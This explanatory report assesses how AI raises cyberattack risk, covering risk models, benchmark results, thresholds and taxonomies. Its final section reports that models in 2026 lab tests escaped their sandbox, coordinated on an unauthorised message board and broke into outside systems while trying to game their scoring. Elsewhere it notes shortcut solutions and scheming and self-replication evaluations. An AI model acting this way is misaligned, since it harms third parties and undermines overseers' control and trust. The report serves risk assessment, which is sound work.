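The method relies on detailed models. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can more easily answer a narrow question, such as the chance of completing one step, than a broad one that requires them to weigh many things at once. With detailed models, researchers can also see where attackers struggle and match a single step to a single benchmark.

Too much detail makes the model less accurate in other ways. An expert who is asked whether a state could get into a network can draw on experience of all the ways states have done so. If the analyst asks about a list of specific routes instead, the estimate leaves out any route that isn't on the list. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so their combined answers describe an attack nobody would carry out. Each extra step also takes more of the experts' time.

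Leaving out a route that attackers could use lowers the estimated chance of a successful attack. If an attacker can try two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. An unlisted third route with a 10% chance would raise the total to about 50%. Analysts can add a "leak" term to represent causes they have not modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They don't claim to have included every route, so their estimates of success are probably too low wherever attackers have good routes that the model omits.

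They tried to limit these errors by splitting a step only when this made it easier to estimate or revealed a distinct way for AI to help. They kept the steps broad for highly capable state attackers, whose methods are often unknown. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the models least detailed for some of the most dangerous actors.

### Factors that influence one another

The formula treats its four factors as if they were independent, but an attack that succeeds more often will probably attract more attackers. If AI raises the chance of success in the earlier example from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, the harm doubles. If the higher profits also attract twice as many groups, the harm is four times as large.

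SaferAI's models can also overestimate risk, because they hold defences constant. Companies that lose more money will spend more on security, and attackers may run out of easy targets. Defenders can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. The researchers made this assumption partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

It would be hard to include all these connections. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten factors has 45. Scenario 5 has ten factors, and someone would have to estimate each relationship between them, usually with even less evidence than exists for the factors themselves.

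Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with one that starts from the whole system instead of individual attacks. The system-wide approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which, to estimate whether AI-enabled cyber risk crosses a preset limit. SaferAI also uses these networks, but only within a scenario. The system-wide version includes defences directly, but a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Its probability tables also grow very quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten others needs 1,024 separate probabilities. The workshop reached no consensus on which structure suits which risk.

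A more radical alternative would be to skip the steps and ask experts how much damage they expect a given model to cause each year. They could consider everything known about the model, including abilities that no benchmark measures, and allow for changes in profits, defences and government policy. On this view, multiplying narrow estimates only looks rigorous, because the hardest part is deciding what to include in the calculation. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, the organisers' formula has hidden their disagreement.

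There are good replies to this. Experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different kind of attack, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. A defender also can't tell from a single total which step to make harder. And adding statistical links between the factors may not help if experts can't estimate those links well. But these replies defend the formula better as an explanation of risk than as a prediction of it. The best approach is probably to ask experts for both an overall estimate and estimates of each factor, and to treat a large gap between the overall estimate and the formula's result as a sign that the model has left something out.

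None of the nine scenarios covers AI-enabled computer worms, which GovAI's report examined by asking experts broader questions. If AI that can help develop such worms became widely available, the experts' median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 also rose, to about three times as high. The sample was small, the evidence was fragmentary, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help. Still, the second estimate indicates how likely a disaster of a given size is, which SaferAI's expected yearly harm can't.

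### Nine scenarios and the whole risk

Adding up the nine estimates would not show how much an AI model adds to cyber risk as a whole, which a company would like to know when deciding whether to release it. Murray and colleagues tried to choose common and damaging attacks, but often had to narrow a scenario before anyone could estimate it credibly. They would need many more risk models to cover much more of the risk at the same level of detail.

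The scenarios also overlap. In one of the level-2 scenarios, the attackers sell access to other criminals, who then do much of the damage. The researchers assumed that the buyers would use the access for ransom attacks, which other scenarios cover. Adding up the harm from every scenario could therefore count some of it twice, while leaving out harm from attacks that have no scenario. Kaplan and Garrick's rule against overlapping categories would prevent the double counting, but it is hard to follow when criminals buy services from one another.

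The method also probably underestimates risks dominated by a few extreme events, as the researchers acknowledge, because they asked experts about average values and how uncertain those averages were. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe of catastrophic cyberattacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would black out around 100 million people for about a week, causing roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Scenario 8 covers attacks on large facilities, but an average based mainly on past incidents provides little information about an event so far outside experience.

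The models also omit the provider's safeguards. They assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people could still get around the protections on leading models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. A risk register would need that factor, since otherwise the entry's estimated harm would stay the same however much the provider spent on safeguards.

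### The benchmarks and the method in 2026

Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, is now nearly saturated. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put its top score at about 93% and excluded it from their analysis because it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The best BountyBench result they listed was 5 of 47 tasks solved on the first attempt. That score may be out of date, because developers have released stronger models since July.

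SaferAI's rules require benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so every factor linked to Cybench now needs a new indicator. The estimated curves also stop at the hardest task, so two future models that solve all of Cybench could receive the same estimate for those factors even if one would help an attacker much more than the other.

Anterola and colleagues instead relied mainly on a simulated company network in which an AI must complete a 32-step attack by itself. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished. Among models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A test of a whole attack requires less extrapolation than a set of separate problems. But the simulated attack resembles only scenarios 5 and 6, and its objective differs from theirs. The other seven scenarios still lack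 a comparable test.

They also added a factor for how a company releases its model. The public's exposure to risk is highest when anyone can download the model, lower when users need an account, and lowest when only selected users have access. Starting from about $500 billion of global cyber damage a year, they estimated that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require restrictions that cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They chose the main inputs themselves and describe the result as illustrative. The starting figure alone could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

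Their proposed minimum threshold for added safeguards does not depend on any of these dollar figures. A model crosses it when the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate on the simulated network is above zero. With their statistical method, a single success is always enough, so one lucky run can decide the matter, which they intended the rule to prevent. The threshold is easy for outsiders to check, and finishing such an attack at all is a reasonable warning sign. But it measures only one kind of ability, so a model could stay below it and still help amateurs deceive people, the scenario where SaferAI estimated the largest increase in harm.

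## Google DeepMind's attack patterns drawn from incident records

SaferAI took its seven types of cyberattack from a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). The researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and reduced them to a few representative patterns. They then worked out which stages of an attack cost the most and tested an AI model on those stages.

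### From 12,000 records to seven patterns

Records from Google's threat intelligence staff show how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model, and at which stage of an attack they did so. To find out which attacks are common and damaging, the researchers also used a list of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and detailed break-in reconstructions by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns.

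Google DeepMind then selected attacks based on how often they occur, how much damage they can do, and how much AI is likely to help with them. This produced seven patterns: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks through previously unknown software flaws, and two kinds of attack on web applications.

This selection is less arbitrary than a list from a workshop. A critic who doubts that denial of service belongs can consult data on how common and harmful such attacks are. But the selection also depended on judgement, because the third criterion is a forecast. Rodriguez and colleagues don't explain how they weighed the three criteria or which patterns they rejected, and outsiders can't repeat the selection because they don't have Google's records of Gemini use.

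Like SaferAI's scenarios, the patterns overlap. For example, the paper lists ransomware under malware but includes a ransomware attack among its examples of phishing. The patterns also don't specify an actor, a target or a harm, so a company would have to add these, as SaferAI did, to turn them into threat-actor scenarios.

### Finding the expensive stages

The researchers divided each attack into seven stages and looked for "bottlenecks", the stages that are hardest for attackers. They reasoned that if AI greatly reduces the resources needed for a demanding stage, more people can carry out the attack, and those who already could can attack more often.

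To check their initial list of bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen notorious attacks. One was the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, a real counterpart to the hospital entry. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how much work and money each stage would require from a typical Google security expert without AI. The researchers converted the work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

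| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Communicating with the compromised system | 3 | 6% |
| Establishing a foothold | 2 | 3% |

With only thirteen attacks in the sample, a single attack can greatly change an average. Including the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

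The choice of a Google professional as the attacker matters more for a risk register. A stage that takes a professional one afternoon might stop an amateur altogether, yet the 10% rule would probably exclude it. An entry about a gang of modest skill would require repeating the exercise with that gang as the attacker.

The rule can also miss savings that are spread across many stages. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $36,000 to prepare the tools. If AI made that stage free, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI halved the cost of every stage, the budget would pay for twice as many, even though each bottleneck would keep the same share of the total cost.

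### Fifty challenges and their replacements

For the tests, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside developer. Each challenge tested at least one bottleneck skill, and none was public, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers during training. A reviewer can see which attack stage a challenge represents and whether the model completed it, which makes the entries testable in a way that "the model helps with malware" is not.

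An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting software flaws. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, so one more success could have doubled either of the lowest two. Still, the researchers noted that existing evaluations focused mostly on exploiting flaws, where this model did worst. Because they started from whole attacks, they also tested skills that others had neglected.

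The researchers had planned to turn the results into a score for how much cheaper AI makes an attack. The paper includes success rates and a chart of possible savings by stage, but no such score, so readers have to judge how much money a solved challenge would save an attacker. The researchers concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, without any breakthrough abilities.

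The hard challenges remained difficult for about eight months. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google made at least ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, though Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them without one.

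Google had expected the challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder ones. These simulate entire attacks and extend the tests to all seven patterns. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed an early-warning threshold but not the "critical capability level", which a model reaches when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

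Models have since improved much on other developers' tests. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw, by 1 December 2026. Some evaluators, such as Irregular with *FrontierCyber*, now test models on real products with their normal defences in place. Assessors should therefore tie each register entry to a stage of an attack and expect to replace the test for that stage, perhaps within a year. The cost estimates should last longer because they describe attacks without AI.

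### What incident records leave out

Incident records include only attempts that somebody noticed. Google could see what known groups asked Gemini, but not what people did with open models on their own computers. A record of known groups would also leave out an amateur whom nobody was tracking. Because people have little reason to keep asking a model for help it can't give, records from a time of weak models will under-represent the attacks that stronger models make possible. Records of misuse also exclude attacks that a model carries out without a malicious user.

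Anthropic's records have similar limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who left few traces.

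All 13,873 actions in the study fit existing categories in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI also used, but those categories missed what made the most dangerous attackers different. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It had the AI carry out long sequences of the attack by itself, and the catalogue had no category for that. Counting techniques would therefore have missed one of the year's most important changes. Google DeepMind's patterns date from before that campaign. Its researchers planned to keep updating them, but they can add a new kind of attack only after somebody has recognised it.

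Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The score is Anthropic's own and covers only people it caught. Most of the companies' entries describe an actor mainly by skill. If the finding holds more widely, those entries leave out something important about how the actor uses the AI.

### More attacks of a familiar kind

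Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attacks by AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers exploited known weaknesses, and their tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and organisations could have prevented nearly all of them by following standard security advice.

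This is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues concluded about speed and scale 20 months earlier, and it supports the decision to start from common attacks. It also shows how much can be missing from a single company's records. The NCSC attributed the change largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. When attackers run an open model themselves, no provider has a log of what they did.

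Even national agencies can struggle to detect a rise in incidents as it happens. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because people could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements may refer to different measures, or the evidence may have changed within three weeks. In either case, reviewing a company's register once a year would be too slow.

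An entry that consists of an actor, a pathway and a harm may not show that AI has made attacks cheaper and more frequent. Suppose criminal groups make 20 attempts a year to shut down hospitals in one country, and 5% succeed. AI then makes attempts so cheap that the groups make 100 a year, with the same success rate. Successful attacks rise from one a year to five, but the scenario's description doesn't change because the actor, pathway and harm are the same. The likelihood column should change if it records the expected number of attacks per year, but it will stay at 5% if it records the chance that an attempt succeeds.

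The harm can also grow faster than the number of attacks. When one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances can go to the next one, but if four hospitals in the same region close theirs in the same week, there may be nowhere nearby to go. An entry about one hospital doesn't cover this, so the register would need another entry for simultaneous attacks.

Some rules that companies apply to scenarios have the same weakness. Meta's 2025 test for critical risk was whether a model uniquely enabled a scenario, so more attacks of a familiar kind would not have met it. Under the EU Code's rule on similar models, five times as many attacks on hospitals are arguably not a "materially different" scenario, though the separate condition about a material increase in risk should still rule out reduced duties.

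Google's critical level allows for volume in principle, because expected harm rises with the number of attacks, but its tests are less suitable for measuring it. Google concentrated on the 12 hardest challenges and then on 13 complete attacks, and a model could fail all of these while making thousands of simple attacks affordable. For attacks like those of autumn 2026, it would be more useful to measure what each attempt on an easy target costs and how many targets a model can attack at once. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measures of time and scalability but didn't report results for either.

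### Criticism of the thresholds, and company practice

Jackson, Raman and colleagues warned in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), published before the autumn attacks, that companies might be watching for the wrong thing. They found that many cyber thresholds relied solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and were only weakly connected to evidence. Many used a strict yes-or-no cut-off, undefined words such as "meaningful", or an unclear baseline. Some didn't make clear whether the company was assessing the model alone or in the hands of an expert.

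They also thought companies paid too much attention to novel threats. They gave the example of Meta's first cyber scenario, an automated break-in at a fully patched company, which they called a low-probability event. A company that concentrated on it could overlook small improvements in ordinary attacks that together shift the balance against defenders. The NCSC's account from November fits this warning. But the break-in has also become much more plausible, because two models completed a full attack on a simulated company network in 2026, so a register needs entries for both the break-in and the gradual improvements in ordinary attacks.

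A few thresholds came closer to measuring volume. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI, in an early version of its framework, suggested treating a model as high risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. That threshold could have flagged a model that only made familiar attacks cheaper, but OpenAI later removed it. The developer Magic uses a tenfold fall in cost as its threshold, but only for discovering new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

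Their remedy is to split each threshold into measurable elements, link these to several scenarios, and combine them in a Bayesian network. The probabilities can then change when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, an assessor believes there is a 20% chance that AI has made attacks on hospitals cheap enough for mass use. A marked rise in reported attacks would be 80% likely if it has, and 30% likely if it hasn't, because better detection could also cause one. After such a rise, the probability doubles:

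(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

Unlike a pass-or-fail test of capability, a network like this can account for volume. But its result depends on the accuracy of the three starting figures, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that experts often disagree. Security companies, a major source of such data, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Somebody also has to keep revising the network's structure as attacks change, and the network can't determine how much risk society should accept. The paper illustrates the approach with a case study of phishing but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

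The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks, based on discussions among its members, describes industry practice as combining imagined scenarios with incident records. It recommends that companies write detailed scenarios specifying the actor, the weaknesses, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact, then update them using incident reports and threat intelligence. It also recommends testing models on known bottlenecks and basing decisions on several kinds of evidence. Much of this is advice, so it is weaker evidence of what companies actually do.

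According to the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' cyber thresholds have converged on two concerns: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out entire attacks on their own. Most frameworks don't discuss what highly skilled groups might gain, although Microsoft's highest threshold includes "a well-resourced and expert actor". The report leaves open how to treat cumulative uplift, where a model helps each novice only a little but helps so many that defenders can't keep up. A company can't answer that from its own test results alone, because it would also need regular figures from agencies such as the NCSC on attempted attacks, including those that used other companies' models.

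## Generating scenarios from a taxonomy

Developers who draw their scenarios from incident records or expert workshops tend to arrive at the same few risks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), common threat models among major developers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A developer could instead start from a taxonomy, a fixed classification of factors that contribute to harm, and look for scenarios in every category. The resulting scenarios would depend less on who attended a workshop, and reviewers could see which categories nobody had examined.

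### Starting from the system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a taxonomy of this kind in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They build on methods that engineers use to estimate the chance of rare disasters in nuclear plants and spacecraft. They criticize current AI assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. Their taxonomy divides the characteristics of a system and its surroundings, which they call "aspects", into four categories.

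| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Software engineering, life sciences |
| Affordances | The inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act | Access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | People's bodies, public infrastructure, ecosystems |

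The published version has 61 aspects in 10 groups. Two finer levels give only example hazards, because Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. Assessors have to add the hazards relevant to their own system, with help from sources such as MITRE ATT&CK and AI incident databases.

Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Suppose a provider already has an entry for a ransom attack on one hospital. If its assessors raise "speed and scale" but leave the model's hacking ability unchanged, they will probably think of simultaneous attacks on every hospital in a region. Assessors also ask whether harm would come from the system doing something too well or doing it badly. In more thorough assessments, they look for pairs of aspects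 that are more dangerous together than separately.

They then trace pathways in two directions. Working forwards, they start from an aspect such as advanced reasoning and follow it through a security weakness and a disrupted service to the people harmed. Working backwards, they start from the harm and ask what could have caused it. For example, patients may die from delayed treatment because a gang locked the hospital's network, or because an emergency dispatch system failed without any attack.

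The backward search can therefore find scenarios that a list of attackers would miss. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 mechanisms by which harm can spread. Targeted misuse is only one of them, and others include malfunction, careless use and small harms that accumulate, so an entry in their framework doesn't have to include a threat actor.

### From probabilities to a report card

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into steps and combine the probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example with three factors, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

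P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

- **P(capability exists)** is the chance that the system has the dangerous ability at all. Tests help to estimate it, but a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't bring the ability out.
- **P(capability misused | exists)** is the chance that somebody misuses the ability during the period of the assessment, if the system has it. This depends on how many people want to, how easily they get access and how well the provider's safeguards work.
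- **P(harm occurs | misused)** is the chance that the misuse leads to the harm in question. This depends on the victims' defences, such as a hospital's backup systems.

In an invented example, a provider thinks there is an 80% chance that its model can carry out the ransom attack. If it can, there is a 50% chance that someone uses it that way within a year, and a 10% chance that such misuse kills at least 20 patients. The estimated probability of the whole scenario is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%.

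Assessors place each scenario in broad bands for likelihood and severity, so they don't have to defend a figure as exact as 4%. There are nine likelihood levels, most of them ten times less likely than the one above. The six severity levels run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. The hospital scenario, with a likelihood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 and at least 20 deaths, gets a 5.

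Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can hide real changes. If new safeguards cut the chance of misuse from 50% to 15%, the scenario's probability falls from 4% to 1.2%, but its risk level stays at 5. The bands can also hide a rise in the number of attacks. If successful attacks on hospitals occur independently and rise from an average of one a year to five, the chance of at least one in a year rises from about 63% to over 99%, but both figures are in the top likelihood band. Assessors would need a separate scenario for the accumulated harm, which the list of mechanisms prompts them to write.

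The report card shows the highest risk level found in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that an average wouldn't hide the worst scenario. Using the maximum also avoids double counting when categories overlap, which they deliberately allow. The hospital attack, for example, could appear under software knowledge, access control and infrastructure. Kaplan and Garrick had to forbid such overlaps because they added probabilities together.

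But a maximum can hide many moderate risks. Suppose a model has ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of killing at least 700 people. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 40%. A single scenario with that probability would get a 7, but the report card shows a 6 because each of the ten scores a 6. Readers would have to check a second output, a matrix that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, to see that there were ten.

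In 2025 the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that its results may not be perfectly reproducible and that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples it provides. They accept less precision on each risk to cover more risks, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That tradeoff is reasonable for finding scenarios, but it gives a weaker basis for deciding whether to release a model, when a company may need to know whether a risk is 1% or 9%.

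### Environment, threat source and capability

A framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, describes scenarios along three dimensions. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. The threat source is whatever could trigger the harm, such as a malicious user, human error, or a misaligned model. The enabling capability is the model's ability that makes the scenario possible. For the hospital attack, these might be a public service with light monitoring, a criminal gang, and the ability to find weaknesses in software.

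Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this analysis to 18 models. It defines "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is reduced. Threat scenarios therefore affect release decisions more directly than under the EU Code, where providers define risk tiers by capabilities.

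No model crossed a red line. The table gives the other results for the seven areas and shows which areas Shanghai AI Lab reassessed in version 1.5 of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

| Area | Result in July 2025 | Version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Assessed, with more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Could not rule out that most models had crossed it | Not among the areas assessed |
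| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed it | Assessed, including models persuading other models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed it | Assessed |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed it | Assessed, with a focus on agents that change as they expand their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed it | Assessed |
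| Collusion between AI agents | No rating | Not among the areas assessed |

The 2025 overview of results lists 11 tests, such as hacking challenges and finding errors in laboratory protocols. It mostly describes what the model does in each test and gives one rating per test, without separate entries for the environment or the threat source. For example, it reports that most models were persuasive enough to cause concern, but not who would use them to persuade whom. The laboratory may have used all three dimensions to design the tests, but the ratings look much more like capability entries than scenarios. The overview gives collusion no rating because that risk can't be assessed only from its relationship to a model's capability.

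The seven areas fall under misuse, loss of control and systemic risks, which are three of the framework's four main categories. The 2025 assessment left the fourth category, which appears to be accidents, empty. This gap is easy to see because the framework includes the category, whereas a similar gap would be harder to notice in a list like Meta's.

However, a fixed taxonomy didn't keep the assessments complete. Version 1.5 left out biological and chemical risks, even though the laboratory had been least able to offer reassurance about these and had called for more detailed threat modelling of them. Both remained in the taxonomy, since the second edition of the framework, from July 2026, still sets red lines for them.

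*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) adapted the approach to models that anyone can download. The companion framework, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals but not in one without them.

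Tse and colleagues also divide users into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They stress that the tiers interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. A register with a separate entry for each tier could miss this, because ordinary users would be rated as unable to remove the safeguards, and professional teams might be assessed only for attacks they carry out themselves.

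### Threat profiles in the US draft guidance

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, has a simpler structure. In it, NIST asks developers to keep a list of "threat profiles", each pairing a kind of malicious actor with a harmful task that actor might use the model for. In the hospital example, the actor would be a criminal group and the task a ransom attack. NIST released a second draft for comment in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and still a draft.

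A threat profile is similar to a threat-actor scenario, and more specific than the EU Code requires a scenario to be. Requiring an actor makes sense in guidance about misuse, but a company whose register contained only threat profiles could not include the failed dispatch system, which has no threat actor.

### Empty cells and missing dimensions

A taxonomy makes some omissions easy to find. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from a model's competence or its failure, and whether one AI agent or several are involved. Chin classes CBRN risk as intentional. Changing that value to "unintentional" produces an accidental release scenario, which the companies' novice entries cover poorly.

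A filled cell is much weaker evidence than an empty one. It shows only that somebody wrote at least one scenario for that combination, which may include thousands of possible events. A taxonomy that simply divides harms into intentional and unintentional covers every harm, but a company could fill both cells with two scenarios and still overlook nearly all the risks that matter.

A taxonomy also cannot show that a whole dimension is missing. With three dimensions, the same gang using the same model through the same service falls into one cell, whether or not the hospitals have working backups. An assessor could fill every cell without noticing that the backups matter. Anthropic found a gap of this kind in MITRE ATT&CK, which had no category for AI systems acting by themselves.

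Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid this problem by deriving their categories from first principles, asking what an AI system needs in order to perceive, process information, act and affect the world. This approach should cover the system broadly, but it is less useful for describing attackers, because none of the 61 aspects describes an attacker's skill, resources or intent. An assessor could work through all of them without considering whether the attacker was an amateur or a state.

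Researchers have not agreed on a set of dimensions for classifying risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that existing frameworks classify risks by source, consequence, context of use or the governance they require, and it treats these approaches as complementary. Chin calls the categories in the literature "fairly subjective". The value assigned to a risk on a given dimension can also be disputed. Chin classes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, although most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders.

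A taxonomy doesn't guarantee coverage, because the choice of dimensions is itself somewhat arbitrary. It is still better than an arbitrary choice of scenarios, because critics can argue about four dimensions more easily than about hundreds of scenarios that nobody wrote down. Companies can also add a category for "everything else" or check one taxonomy against another, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend when they refer assessors to outside catalogues.

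### Keeping the work manageable

Each dimension added to improve coverage multiplies the number of cells. Chin's seven dimensions, six with two values and one with three, make 192 combinations. In Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy, the 10 groups of aspects form 45 pairs, but the 61 individual aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 sets of three. SaferAI, whose own classification produced 560 combinations, notes that the result of such an exercise can be overwhelming.

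Each proposal limits the work differently. Wisakanto and colleagues offer 11 versions of their procedure, from a quick pass over the groups to a study of every aspect, its interactions and the ways harm might spread. For a standard assessment they recommend a middle version that rates groups and examines interactions. They rely on known or imagined threats instead of going through every set of three aspects. Chin applies the seven dimensions to only six risks, three of which leading companies already test for. Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, and lighter checks for models well below the frontier. NIST's draft saves work by leaving out accidents.

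These shortcuts bring back some of the selection that the taxonomy was supposed to replace. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors decide which pathways to examine within each aspect by first guessing how severe they are, drawing partly on "prominent threat models". The commonly discussed risks are therefore likely to get the most attention again. But before moving on to the next aspect, assessors also have to record why they think they have examined enough scenarios, which gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. Meta and SaferAI published no such record for the scenarios they left out.

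## Harms with no malicious user: the 2026 laboratory incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had meant its models to attack anyone outside the tests, and no malicious user took part. A risk register built only from threat actors would have had no place to list such an event in advance.

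### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data and login credentials. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, was also involved.

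The models were trying to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents (separate running copies of the models) did and wrote. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason the agents gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The attack did not improve their scores. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence on those comes mainly from the two companies involved.

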